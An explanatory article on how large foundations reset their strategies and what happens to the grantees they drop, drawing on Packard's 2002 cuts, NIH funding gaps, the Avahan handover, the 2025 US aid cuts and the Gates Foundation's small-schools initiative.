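# Strategy resets at large foundations and the grantees left behind

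## How foundation grants work and how they end

A private foundation is a charity that gets most of its money from one source, usually a family or a company, and spends it mainly on grants to other organizations. Large foundations sometimes make a strategy reset, which means they replace their goals, or their way of pursuing them, and stop funding a whole group of grantees (the organizations that receive the grants) at once, regardless of how well each one performed. The Gates Foundation did this when it stopped funding small high schools. Resets most affect organizations and fields that depend on a single funder, such as AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

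The American tax agency, the IRS, divides charities into private foundations and public charities. Public charities include churches, hospitals, schools and organizations that raise money from many donors. Organizations that rely on donors have to keep persuading people to give. A foundation with an endowment, meaning a stock of invested wealth, can change course more freely than most of its grantees can because it doesn't have to keep raising money.

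US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly five percent of its endowment each year. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* lists the penalties as a 30 percent tax on any shortfall, then a further 100 percent if the foundation has not made it up within 90 days of a notice. In a survey by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (GEO), an association of funders, 55 percent of endowed foundations reported paying out more than the minimum, according to GEO's *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025). The law leaves the choice of recipients to the foundation, so one that meets the minimum can drop forty grantees, take on forty others and still comply.

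### Who decides

The Ford Foundation's trustees choose its president and decide which subjects and regions it will fund. Within the budget they approve, the president and senior staff sign off on about 1,400 grants a year, which the trustees review at three meetings each year, according to the Ford Foundation's *Board of Trustees*. The MacArthur Foundation's board has more control over individual grants, approving every grant above $500,000 as well as the grantmaking areas, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Our Governance*.

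Grantees mostly deal with a program officer, the foundation employee who chooses and manages grants in one area. Inside Philanthropy's *How Do Foundations Make Grantmaking Decisions?* reports that staff commonly recommend grants and the board usually makes the final decision, but the process before that varies a great deal between foundations. At MacArthur, a program officer invites an organization to draft a proposal that fits a specific program strategy. The grantees that a foundation funds under one strategy make up a portfolio.

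A grant depends on two judgments by the foundation, one about its own strategy and one about the organization. Good work and a friendly program officer help with the second, but they do little to protect a grantee when the board reconsiders the strategy. The program officer may lose their job in the same decision.

A living donor or a donor's family can matter more than any of these people. The Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, works under the direction of Bill Gates and the governing board, according to the foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet*. At the David and Lucile Packard Foundation in 2003, three daughters and a son-in-law of the founders held four of the eleven board seats.

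### How long a grant lasts, and what happens after

Most grants are short. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) used a decade of grantee surveys from before the pandemic and found that 57 percent of grants ran for two years or more. About 21 percent were general operating support, which a grantee may spend on anything within its mission. Only 12.4 percent were both. Funders have become more flexible since, but the headline figures overstate the change. GEO found that 87 percent of grantmakers made at least some multiyear grants in 2025, up from 79 percent in 2017, but a single such grant is enough for a funder to be counted. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which GEO cites as an example of reliable funding, has a median grant of two years and would like to reach three. In a survey reported in *From Belief to Practice* (Smith, 2026), 80 percent of foundations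 made one-year operating grants and 32 percent made longer ones.

Very few grants run past four years, according to O'Reilly's *To Renew or Not to Renew?*, an extract from a handbook for grantmakers. An organization that plans to exist for ten years is therefore counting on several renewals, and it isn't entitled to any of them.

Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* (January 2024), a project grant runs from a start date to an end date. The document contains the entire agreement between the parties, so an encouraging conversation about the next grant adds nothing to it. A sample contract from the Dana Foundation (2024) states more bluntly that the foundation's "sole obligation" is to supply the money on the agreed terms.

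A grantee has more protection before the end date. Both contracts let the foundation stop paying early for much the same reasons: unsatisfactory progress, a change in the grantee's leadership, control or tax status, and failure to comply with the agreement. A change in the foundation's own strategy is not listed, though the funder may also act on "other factors" that it reasonably believes threaten the work. But the Council on Foundations' *Multi-Year Grants* warns foundations that an unconditional multiyear grant counts as a pledge, which many states treat as legally binding, and that a grantee could sue if the payments stopped. Even where state law gives a grantee no right to sue at first, it may gain one if it has started a building in reliance on the promise. A foundation that resets its strategy therefore has good reason to let existing grants run out and decline to make new ones.

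The handbook explains that foundations don't promise more because nobody can predict, on the day of the grant, whether a project will succeed. That is a fair reason to withhold a promise from a project that might fail, but a weaker reason for dropping one that succeeded. In those cases, foundations more often want to stay free to change how they spend their money. The Council on Foundations gives the example of a foundation with $500,000 a year to give, which promises a food bank $200,000 annually for three years. Its endowment then falls by 30 percent and its grants budget shrinks to $350,000. After paying the food bank, it has $150,000 left for everybody else, half of what it had before. Smith also mentions boards that fear locking in commitments across uncertain economic cycles. One nonprofit leader whom Buteau and colleagues surveyed suspected that funders were "keeping the exit door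 open".

### Five kinds of ending

An exit is the end of a foundation's funding for a program, a place or a field. A reset usually leads to at least one exit, but funding can also end for other reasons, and the grantee's position afterward differs considerably depending on the reason.

The simplest case is a funder that declines to renew one grantee's funding because the work was poor. The strategy stays the same, other grantees keep their funding, and the decision reflects the funder's judgment of that organization. Bridgespan's *Saying Goodbye* (2016), a short guide from a consultancy that advises donors and nonprofits, notes that a donor may be reluctant to recommend a grantee that produced no results, whereas a donor whose interests have changed can introduce its old grantees to new funders. When a grantee loses funding in a strategy reset, outsiders see only the lost grant and may guess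 the wrong cause.

A budget cut begins with the foundation's own finances. The Packard Foundation, created in 1964 by a co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard and his wife, held most of its wealth in that company's stock, partly because he had asked the trustees to keep it. When the share price fell, the foundation's assets dropped from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). The foundation cut its grants budget by $416.3 million, or two-thirds, and laid off 60 of its 160 staff. It also stopped supporting a nine-year, $20 million effort to improve science teaching at 30 tribal colleges. At one of them, in Harlem, Montana, students and teachers were using a Packard-funded laboratory to test water polluted by a gold mine.

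The collapse in assets determined how much Packard had to cut, but the foundation chose where to cut. It kept its large commitments to a children's hospital and a marine research institute, both of which mattered to the founders. It narrowed its work on children to focus on preschool for every child in California, and gave up grants on foster care, food policy and welfare. Its president, Richard Schlosberg, said he had wanted "to challenge old assumptions". A severe budget cut can therefore include a strategy reset. A useful test of which one ended a grant is whether the grantee would have kept its money if the assets had held up. The tribal colleges probably would have, at least for a while, but it is harder to say for the foster-care groups.

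In a spend-down, a foundation plans to give away all its assets and close by a set date. The largest example is the Gates Foundation. In *My new deadline*, Bill Gates announced in 2025 that it will spend more than $200 billion before closing on December 31, 2045. Under its original charter, it would have closed several decades after its founders' deaths. Older descriptions of the plan are out of date, including the one in the Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Foundation Exits*, which has the foundation closing 20 years after the death of its trustees. *Foundation Exits* also cites an estimate that about 19 percent of family foundations established between 2010 and 2014 plan to spend down, compared with 3 percent of those established before 1970.

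A spend-down eventually ends every grant, but it gives grantees long notice, and a careful funder can use that time to help them prepare. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation's *210 Goodbyes* (2018) reports that, soon after deciding to close, the foundation built a tool for judging how well its grantees would cope and hired a director to help program staff use it. However, a foundation with a closing date can still end programs early, as the Gates Foundation could in 2030.

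The last kind of ending is the funder's collapse. In the other endings, a foundation can usually pay what it has already promised, but after a collapse the money may be gone. Something similar happened to *Pacific Standard*, an American magazine, in 2019. Its publisher, the nonprofit Social Justice Foundation, relied on money from the company SAGE Publishing and shut down abruptly when SAGE decided it needed that money for its core business. According to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, the magazine's editor, Nicholas Jackson, wrote that he and his colleagues had repeatedly heard that they were "over-performing" and had a long-term commitment. SAGE had made a business decision and was not bankrupt, so this was not a true collapse, but the effect on the magazine was much the same.

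### A reset from review to last payment

A reset normally starts with a strategy review, which a new president may order or a disappointing evaluation may prompt. Staff and trustees reconsider the foundation's theory of change, its account of how its spending will lead to the result it wants. Grantees often feel the effects before the foundation decides anything. Jarvis (2021) writes in *Opening up on strategy* that a review means a period of limbo in grantmaking at best, and at worst the funder leaves the grantee's field. Reviews are also common. In a group of seven large funders of good-governance work that Jarvis worked with, at least one was entering or leaving a strategy process at any given moment.

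After the board decides, the foundation notifies its grantees, ideally before announcing the decision publicly. Some grantees also receive a tie-off grant, a final grant that gives them time to find other money or close in an orderly way. The last payment may arrive a year or more later, when the foundation has already moved on to other work.

Packard's cuts had a financial cause but followed the same course, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy recorded the dates. In 2002 the trustees asked Schlosberg and the director of programs, Carol Larson, to work out with staff what they would keep if they had to cut their budgets by 40 or 50 percent. The board approved a plan in September. That month the foundation wrote to grantees suggesting that many grants would not be renewed, and in December it wrote again to those that now fell outside its programs. Schlosberg says he called most of the affected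 groups himself. The foundation honored all its multiyear commitments and set aside at least $20 million to ease the transition for charities that it had cut or soon would. Grantees praised the foundation's candor, but the transition money equaled only about 5 percent of the reduction in the grants budget.

Other funders have managed the sequence worse. Bridgespan mentions one that had no plan for explaining its change in priorities, so grantees found out from the media. Another moved its program staff to new areas while the old grants were still running, and nobody answered the grantees' calls and emails.

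Nobody seems to have measured when grantees usually learn of a strategy reset, and the evidence is a handful of anecdotes. Packard's grantees heard after the board had voted, as one would expect, since a program officer cannot announce a decision the trustees have not yet made. If this timing is typical, grantees may sense trouble during the review but get firm news only when it is too late to argue.

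How grantees can respond to the news depends on how much of their income is at stake. Funder concentration is the share of an organization's or field's money that comes from its largest source or few largest sources. When it is high, survival depends on replacement funding, which is money from elsewhere that fills the gap. The loss can also harm organizations that have never dealt with the foundation, because some grantees are intermediaries, which pass foundation money or services on to others.

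### Two questions about any exit

People who argue about a foundation's exit tend to confuse whether the funder was right to leave with how leaving affected the grantees. A foundation may be right to abandon an approach that does not work and still wreck capable organizations by the way it leaves. It may also leave for a poor reason and do little harm because other funders step in. Judging the decision requires knowing whether the program worked and what else the money could have bought. The effect on grantees has to be judged from records of their budgets and staff in the years afterward, and of whether the work continued.

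The comments on Packard show how easily people mix the question of whether a cut was right with the question of what it did to grantees. In 2000 the foundation had awarded $43.8 million through a program that helped nonprofits run themselves better, and in the cuts it kept $3 million. Colburn Wilbur, a trustee, defended the decision, saying that Packard had built up that sector and no longer needed to be its major funder. A consultant to the foundation thought the cuts shortsighted, because the family's favorite commitments had survived at the expense of strategic ones. Others described the effect on grantees. Peter Hero, who ran a community foundation in San Jose, said that small arts groups were "turning everywhere for help" after Packard's arts money fell from $15 million in 2001 to $3.5 million. Richard Williams of the American Indian College Fund expected the loss to "devastate" science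 at the tribal colleges. Williams could have been correct about the harm even if Wilbur was right about the decision. But the article appeared in March 2003, about three months after the second letter, too early for anyone to know how the colleges would fare.

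## What depending on one funder costs: theory and statistical tests

Every grant that a foundation renews uses money that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose a foundation that pays for rural clinics learns that spending the same money on vaccines would save twice as many lives. The clinics may be excellent, but the foundation saves fewer people than it could each year it keeps funding them. This is the main argument for strategy resets, and under it a grantee's survival has no value in itself. Falk and Martin (2026), in *Nonprofits Have Options*, similarly criticize funders, boards and leaders for often treating a nonprofit's survival as an unquestioned good.

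The freedom to leave also lets a foundation take risks. Suppose a hypothetical foundation backs untested ideas at $1 million a year each, and one in five works. If it has to fund every idea for ten years, each success costs it $50 million on average, because it also pays for four failures in full. Being able to drop the failures after three years lowers that to $22 million. A foundation that could never leave would sensibly stick to safe projects.

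Abrupt exits can harm grantees because grantees adapt to their funders. They hire people with the skills the funder's plan requires, adopt the funder's way of measuring results, and turn down work that doesn't fit. Economists call this relationship-specific investment, because it is worth much less outside the relationship. A grantee that has spent two years training staff to run one foundation's program can't use that training to win a grant from a foundation that wants something else.

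Grantees also neglect what they would need without the funder. Ron argues in *A Human Rights Funding Tragedy Foretold* that this happened to local human rights groups that lived on foreign aid. Foreign money was plentiful when most of them started, so few had to develop the skills, staff and social ties to raise money at home. Abrupt exits eventually hurt foundations too, because grantees that expect one will invest less in the funder's plan.

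A foundation can accept both arguments and leave slowly. A better use for the money may justify an exit, but rarely one at a month's notice. With a year's notice, the foundation gives up whatever the new grants would have achieved that year beyond what the old ones achieve. In the case of the clinics and the vaccines, the delay would still mean fewer lives saved.

A funder's freedom to leave may make its grantees more cautious. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, cites research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists longer and freer grants than the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The institute's scientists were more likely to produce high-impact papers and to explore new directions. But Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, caution that nobody yet knows when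 long-term stability makes scientists bolder.

### Resource dependence theory

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, is the standard account of what dependence does to an organization. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) summarizes the core of the theory as the idea that an organization's environment consists of other organizations with their own interests, and that any of them controlling something the organization can't do without has power over it.

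According to AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations*, the power that comes from controlling a resource depends on how important the resource is, how few people or organizations control it, and how much discretion they have over who gets it. A foundation that supplies 80 percent of a grantee's budget has a lot of power on all three counts. The grantee can't run without the money and can't quickly replace it, and the foundation is free to give it to someone else.

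The theory is mostly about control, so it implies that dependence harms a grantee even if the funder never leaves. A dependent grantee may drop a project that its program officer dislikes, or keep quiet about a strategy it thinks is failing. The funder's exit is the extreme case. Scott and Davis's textbook on organizations describes two of the remedies that follow from the theory. An organization can grow, because size gives it slack to absorb a shock and more time to see one coming, or it can keep alternatives open so that no single partner is indispensable. Growing on one foundation's money doesn't reduce dependence on that foundation and may increase it. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory doesn't include an estimate of how much safer an extra funder makes a grantee, but some simple arithmetic gives an idea.

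### One funder or four

The figures in this example are hypothetical. An organization spends $1 million a year. Small donors reliably give 20 percent of that, and foundations give the other 80 percent. Each foundation has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, and we assume for now that nobody replaces the ones that leave.

If one foundation gives the whole 80 percent, the chance that it stays for five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance of losing it is about 41 percent. If four foundations give 20 percent each and decide independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.41⁴, or about 3 percent, but the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88 percent.

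| Share of budget lost within five years (hypothetical) | One foundation giving 80% | Four independent foundations giving 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | – | 34% |
| 40% | – | 35% |
| 60% | – | 16% |
| 80% | 41% | 3% |
| Expected loss | 33% of budget | 33% of budget |

The expected loss is the same either way, since 41 percent of 80 is about 33. Having more funders makes a catastrophic loss less likely and a smaller one more likely. Whether that helps depends on how large a loss the organization can survive. If losing 60 percent of its budget would close it, four funders cut the chance of closure from 41 percent to 19 percent. If losing 40 percent would close it, four funders raise that chance from 41 percent to 54 percent.

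That 54 percent overstates the problem, because with four funders the losses usually come in different years. The chance of losing two or more of the four in any one year is about 5 percent. If an organization can replace each lost funder before the next year begins, it has a 24 percent chance of losing two or more in the same year at some point in the five years.

The protection also depends on the foundations deciding separately. If all four follow the same adviser or react to the same news and always leave together, the chance of losing everything goes back to 41 percent. Even a partial link raises the risk considerably. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance of an event that drives out all four, and that separate risks bring each foundation's total yearly chance of leaving to the same 10 percent as before. The chance of losing all four within five years is then 23 percent,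 compared with 3 percent if they decide separately. In a field like AI safety, where one grantmaker supplies most of the philanthropic money, an organization may struggle to find four independent funders.

Reserves give an organization time to replace lost funding. The organization spends about $83,000 a month and holds $500,000 in reserve, enough for six months of spending. If its only foundation leaves, it is short $67,000 a month and the reserve lasts seven and a half months. If one of four foundations leaves, it is short less than $17,000 a month and the reserve lasts two and a half years. If finding a new funder takes 18 months, the organization with four foundations has a year to spare, while the organization with one runs out of money more than ten months before then. A tie-off grant worth six months of the old funding would let the single-funder organization last thirteen and a half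 months. To reach 18 months, it would also have to cut its spending by a fifth as soon as the regular payments stopped.

### Does spreading revenue keep nonprofits alive?

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas with American tax returns, which record types of income rather than individual funders. *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019), one of the largest tests, followed 272,729 US public charities between 2005 and 2015. It counted charities as dissolved if they failed to file with the IRS for three years in a row and permanently lost their tax exemption. By that measure, 9,663 (3.5 percent) dissolved. The study used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk of closing among organizations still open.

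Lu and colleagues found that charities with more diversified revenue were less likely to dissolve, a result statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Charities that earned most of their income from fees had a 6.24 percent lower risk of dissolving than the rest. Lu and colleagues describe these findings as correlations. A well-run charity may be good at both attracting different kinds of money and staying open, and some of the dissolved charities had probably merged or finished their work.

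For the question of depending on one funder, their measure has a bigger problem. They sorted revenue into four types (contributions, program fees, investment income and everything else) and calculated

(1 − the sum of the squared shares) ÷ (1 − ¼)

so that a charity with a single type of revenue scores 0 and one with four equal types scores 1. A charity that lives entirely on one foundation's grants scores 0, but so does one that lives on grants from forty foundations. The one-funder and four-funder organizations in the example above would get identical scores.

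Other studies have found the opposite effect. *Revenue composition and financial health* found that diversification harmed the financial health of 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits between 2003 and 2020. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager pooled the results of studies on diversification in a 2019 meta-analysis. In *Is diversification of revenue good for nonprofit financial health*, a Nonprofit Quarterly article for managers, they write that the pros and cons are "about even". The results conflict partly because researchers define financial health differently. Some measure growth and others measure volatility, profit margins or survival, and a strategy that helps with one can hurt another.

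Hung and Hager also explain why an extra source of income can leave a nonprofit worse off. Each source requires staff time and its own expertise, and a government contract may not cover the full cost of the service it pays for. One source can also crowd out another. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, feels that this is enough support, and ignores an appeal that would have brought in $150.

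Bridgespan's *Nonprofit Organizations Achieve Significant Scale by Focusing on Concentration, Not Diversification* (2024) reports that over 90 percent of very large US nonprofits raised most of their money from a single category of funder. This is weak evidence for relying on one foundation, because a category such as government or philanthropy can contain hundreds of separate funders, and a sample of organizations that grew very large leaves out those that concentrated their revenue and failed.

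The research supports the model's warning about funders that leave together. In a University of Georgia dissertation, Choi found that diversification made nonprofits' revenue steadier in normal times but helped less during the 2008 recession. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* recommends that nonprofits look for revenue sources that tend to move in opposite directions, because splitting revenue equally among several sources offers little protection if they all fall at once. It also notes that extreme losses happen more often than expected.

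### Laboratories whose grants came late

American medical research provides cleaner evidence of what happens when a main source of money stops. The NIH supports many university laboratories through a grant called the R01, which lasts four or five years, after which the lab can apply to renew it. Even when the NIH approves a renewal, the money sometimes arrives late. Tham compared labs whose renewals came more than 30 days late with those whose renewals came on time, tracking both from a year before the old grant expired to a year after. This difference-in-differences design cancels out any constant difference between the two groups. Every lab in the sample won its renewal, so the comparison isn't simply between good labs and bad ones.

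Tham used payment records from 31 universities, covering 356 renewals at labs with one R01 (72 of them late) and 693 at labs with several (165 late). At the lowest point, single-grant labs with late renewals spent 96 percent less than those with prompt renewals, and over a 16-month period they spent 52 percent less in total. Some of the early gap probably arose because labs that knew their renewal was coming began spending it in advance. Labs with several R01s kept their spending steady. In the month after the old grant expired, late renewals reduced the number of people on the payroll by 87 percent at single-grant labs and by 22 percent at labs with several.

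Spending at the single-grant labs caught up about nine months after the expiry date, but some staff did not come back. Tham and colleagues followed them through tax and census records. A late renewal raised the chance that staff of single-grant labs had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About half of those who lost their jobs because of the delays seem to have left the country. Those who stayed and kept working earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Late renewals had no effect on jobs or earnings for people at labs with several R01s.

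Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so most of the damage seems to happen early. One lab head told the researchers about a technician who started looking for work while the renewal was uncertain and had taken another job by the time the money came. A foundation's former grantees are worse off than these labs, which did eventually get their money.

Tham detected no effect on the number of papers the labs published, though the estimates were not precise enough to rule one out. Scientists may have used the gap to write up old results, or their universities may have covered essentials with money that doesn't appear in the data. The NIH also didn't delay grants at random, and it may have first funded the projects it thought were best.

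All the R01s came from the NIH, so these results show the value of having several grants that end at different times, but they don't prove that several funders are safer than one. A grantee with two overlapping grants from the same foundation would get some of the same protection in a strategy reset, because foundations usually let existing grants run to their end dates. But the foundation would then renew neither grant. Labs with several R01s were also larger, with a median of eight people on the payroll compared with four, and size alone may have helped them.

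Scientists who lose an R01 can wait years for another. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* covers about 2,650 scientists who held R01s in 2011. In the quarter with the least R01 money, 74 percent had gone at least a year without any by 2021, and their longest gap averaged 3.1 years. In the quarter with the most, half had such a gap, and the longest averaged 2.4 years. Some of these scientists may have had other income or stopped applying, so the averages probably overstate the wait for those who keep applying. Still, the 18 months in the hypothetical example may be optimistic.

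### The Avahan handover

A funder that plans its exit can do much better. In 2003 the Gates Foundation started Avahan, an HIV prevention program in six Indian states that worked with sex workers, men who have sex with men, transgender people and people who inject drugs. Local organizations ran about 200 projects with the foundation's money. The foundation and its partners were discussing a handover by 2005. They transferred 10 percent of the projects to the Indian government in 2009, 20 percent in 2011 and the remaining 70 percent in 2012.

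Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, evaluated the handover as it happened. They surveyed the managers of 80 projects just before the handover and of 70 about a year later, and studied 15 projects closely through interviews and group discussions.

The 2009 round went badly. Preparation began only one to three months beforehand, some outreach workers didn't know a transfer was coming, and the government often issued contracts months late, which left projects short of cash and supplies. The foundation and the government then began preparing earlier, about six months ahead in 2011 and nine in 2012. They also built up stocks of condoms and medicines and agreed on who would help the projects afterward. In the 2011 round, 79 percent of managers said the transfer had gone smoothly, as did 93 percent in the much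 larger 2012 round.

The share of the target population that outreach workers contacted each month, and the number of condoms they handed out, held up for at least six months after the transfer. But 63 percent of the projects had their budgets cut, about 30 percent ran out of some supplies within a few months, and more than half had cash-flow problems at some point. Managers often liked the government's closer supervision and clearer guidelines. The people using the services were less happy because they missed the general health care that the projects used to provide, and many resented the new emphasis on HIV testing. Losing small sums for tea and refreshments had a disproportionate effect on morale.

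The evaluation had no comparison group of projects that Gates dropped without preparation, so Bennett and colleagues can only suggest that the preparation made the difference. The improvement from 2009 to 2012 fits that explanation, although relations between the foundation and the government were also getting better. India was also an unusually favorable place to try such preparation. The government had committed to quadrupling its HIV funding, already had about 1,200 similar projects, and wanted to take over Avahan's. Most foundations that leave a field have no such successor. The local organizations still depended on one main funder after the handover, and the government paid more slowly and gave them less flexibility in how they spent the money.

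### The 2025 aid cuts

In 2025 the United States stopped funding many of its foreign grantees with almost no notice. On January 20 it announced a 90-day pause on all foreign aid, and it then dismantled its aid agency, USAID. Within two months of the announcement, Guillén, Stevenson and colleagues surveyed 40 HIV organizations in Latin America and the Caribbean for *Consequences of United States funding suspensions on community‐led HIV services* (2026). Of the 24 that had received American money in the past year, 21 reported a suspension. The typical organization lost access to 46 percent of its annual budget, and two lost access to their entire budgets.

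Of the 18 organizations that answered questions about the consequences, 15 had already let staff or contractors go, and 10 said that the affected programs could not continue without the money. Yet 13 thought they could restart at full scale if the funding came back. The NIH studies give reason to doubt that, since people who lose their jobs in a funding gap don't always wait for it to end. The researchers recruited their small sample of organizations through a network of HIV groups. They also don't report whether the organizations that depended most on American money fared worse, which would have directly tested resource dependence theory.

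Humanity United's *Global Perspectives on U.S. Funding Cuts* (2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 97 people working in peacebuilding. Of the 77 who described their organization's finances, 44 percent said it had less than six months of money left, including 17 percent who said its money had already run out. Humanity United, which funds peacebuilding, recruited respondents through its own contacts and others', and says that they don't represent the whole field.

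In Tajikistan the United States supplied only about 20 percent of the national HIV budget, but two local outreach organizations closed in March 2025, according to *How foreign and domestic pressures on NGOs shape service provision for HIV*. They reopened in December with less capacity. A field can have several large funders while individual organizations in it depend heavily on one.

Replacement funding was especially hard to find because other donors were cutting back too. In 2023 five donors supplied over 90 percent of international HIV funding, and by early 2025 all five had announced cuts of 8 to 70 percent, according to *An update on bloodborne viruses among people who inject drugs*. Donors also cut foreign aid more broadly. Germany cut its aid by 17.4 percent in 2025 and France by 10.9 percent, and 130 countries received less than the year before, according to *Debt relief and remittances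 can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026).

An organization with grants from several of these governments would have looked well diversified in 2024. Private funding was also under strain. One American group that passes funds to local peacebuilders told Humanity United that many of its donors were "overwhelmed by the growing volume of requests". Some of its private and corporate donors had stopped supporting human rights and democracy work, largely because they feared a backlash from the administration.

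## The Gates Foundation's small high schools and what became of them

In September 2000 the Gates Foundation announced its first grants to schools outside its home state of Washington, 11 awards totaling $56 million to promote smaller schools. They were part of a three-year, $350 million commitment to American education, according to Gewertz's *Gates Foundation Awards $56 Million For Small Schools* (2000). At the time, 20 to 30 percent of American teenagers failed to finish high school in four years. Many social scientists thought large schools were partly to blame, because struggling students could go unnoticed in them. They proposed dividing students into programs of 200 to 600, according to BusinessWeek's *Bill Gates Gets Schooled* (2006). Patricia Wasley, who had co-written a study of small schools, called the evidence for them "very compelling", though her husband was about to run a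 small-schools center with money from one of the new grants.

The foundation did not plan to run schools or support them for long. Under the theory of change in Bill Gates's *2009 Annual Letter*, schools would get extra money for a few years to reorganize, then teach much better at the same cost per student as before. In a 2008 speech, *Forum on Education in America*, Gates said the foundation would work with about 8 percent of schools and hope that the other 92 percent copied the good ones. Every school was therefore going to lose its Gates money eventually. The reset took away the prospect of further grants, which mattered most to the organizations that started and coached schools.

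Grantees either opened new schools or divided large high schools into several small ones, often in the same building and with the same teachers. In 2003 the foundation announced $51.2 million for 67 new schools in New York City, according to the Gates Foundation's *New York City Department of Education Receives Grant*. The University of Minnesota's Center for School Change received $7.9 million in 2000 to explore dividing ten schools with a total of 16,000 students. Education Week (2005) reported that by late 2005 the foundation had supported more than 850 new schools and nearly 700 existing ones.

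The usual figures for the whole initiative, which appear in Rondy's *The Human Cost* (2011), a Milwaukee Magazine article, are $2 billion and 2,600 new small schools in 45 states and Washington, D.C. The 2,600 probably includes schools carved out of older ones. Gates used "over $2 billion" for all the foundation's grants to improve high schools, including work on teaching and curriculum, while Education Week (2010) put the spending on small schools alone at nearly $1 billion.

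Tom Vander Ark, who ran the program, said in 2006 that the foundation supplied about a quarter of all philanthropy for American schools, but philanthropy pays for very little of what schools do. The foundation paid out $226 million for high schools in 2005, about 0.04 percent of what governments spent on schools that year, according to figures in Robelen's *Gates Learns to Think Big* (2006). A typical public school could therefore expect to keep most of its income if the foundation left. Intermediaries had less other funding, and several of the largest grants had gone to them, including $52.3 million to New Visions for Public Schools in New York.

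### The retreat, 2005 to 2010

In 2005 the foundation told the two research groups evaluating its high schools that it would stop their eight-year study. The study ended in 2006, after five years, when most of the schools in the sample had been making changes for only three or four. Viadero's *Foundation Shifts Tack on Studies* (2006) reports that Vander Ark said the sample no longer represented the foundation's grants and that a database covering every school would be more useful. Michael Kirst, an education professor at Stanford, objected that changes of this kind take five to ten years to judge. Becky Smerdon, who had helped lead the study, thought it was a good time to stop because the foundation was already turning toward teaching and didn't need another report to persuade it.

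Melinda Gates told BusinessWeek in June 2006 that "we were definitely naive when we first started" about how much cooperation it took from districts and states to break up large schools. Vander Ark told the magazine that the foundation had put too much faith in size alone, according to Rondy, who sees the interview as the start of the retreat. But the couple planned to continue the effort, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary of the same article. Four months later, Robelen reported that the foundation was still starting plenty of small schools, though it now thought new schools more promising than divided large ones. Its spending on advocacy had also grown, from about $276,000 in 2002 to nearly $57 million in 2005.

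The foundation announced the reset on November 11, 2008, at a meeting in Seattle. The audience included the secretary of education and at least four contenders to succeed her, according to Chalkbeat's *Gates Foundation will invest in broad new education agenda* (2008). Gates said most of the new small schools had scored below their district's average in reading and math during the first four years. College attendance had risen by only 2.5 percentage points after five years. The main success was in New York, where the small schools' graduation rates were 18 points above those of comparable schools, but their graduates were no better prepared for college than the city's other students. Few other districts had copied the successful schools. The foundation planned to spend $500 million on data systems and another $500 million on improving teaching. Gates also said the foundation would continue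 its work on school structure.

In his January 2009 letter, Gates wrote that many of the small schools had not improved achievement significantly, and that these tended to be the ones that had avoided radical steps, such as letting principals choose their teachers. He also wrote that the foundation had done worse at changing existing schools than at helping to create new ones. Many schools had better attendance and graduation rates than their peers, but most fell short on the measure the foundation cared about, the share of students who graduated ready for college.

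Gates also wrote that a few schools had "achieved something amazing", and that the foundation would keep paying to replicate the models that worked best. Almost all of these were charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the usual district rules. He named High Tech High in San Diego and KIPP, a charter network with schools in Houston. "Abandoned" therefore fairly describes what happened to most district-run small schools, but it is an exaggeration for some charter networks.

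The foundation ended its funding in stages. In 2009, it stopped most of its funding for early-college high schools, which let teenagers take college courses, according to Zehr's *Cutbacks Force Some Early Colleges to Close Down* (2010). It stopped funding its national small-schools initiative in 2010, according to The Hechinger Report. The foundation welcomed a favorable study of New York's small schools published that year but did not change its priorities. eSchool News (2010) quoted a spokesman as saying that schools, once running, should be "fully sustainable without philanthropic investments".

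### Milwaukee

Milwaukee had an unusually strong case for a grant. In 2003 only 55 percent of its public high school students graduated, and 90 percent attended 15 large schools. Business leaders, the school district, the local university and supporters of private-school vouchers all backed the plan. In July 2003 the foundation awarded the city $17.25 million to create 50 high schools of no more than 400 students each. Dan Grego, who had run small alternative schools in the city for two decades, led the work through an intermediary called TALC New Vision.

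Grego's staff and their partners reviewed 109 proposals and gave planning grants to 56 groups. Forty-two schools opened. Twelve were private, and most of the others belonged to the district in some way. By early 2011, 19 of the 42 had closed. The other 23 taught about one in seven of the city's high school students.

The foundation doesn't seem to have cut any Milwaukee grant short. Grego dates the project from 2003 to 2008, and according to the foundation's records, three smaller grants expired between late 2008 and mid-2009 (*Milwaukee Public Schools* (2005), a second grant to the district in 2006 and *TALC New Vision Program* (2007)).

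Rondy thinks the loss of this money, which averaged $843 per student, helped cause some of the schools to close. The Milwaukee Learning Laboratory and Institute, a teacher-run school, had 173 students. At that rate, it would have received about $146,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two teachers. It closed in June 2010, when a budget cut would have reduced its teachers from nine to seven, although its sophomores' test results were well above the district average.

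Low public funding was a bigger problem for schools outside the district system. The district had about $13,000 per student, while charter schools received $7,775 and private schools that took vouchers received $6,442. The average Gates subsidy covered about a sixth of the funding gap between a charter school and the district, so a charter school that failed for lack of money might well have failed even with the subsidy.

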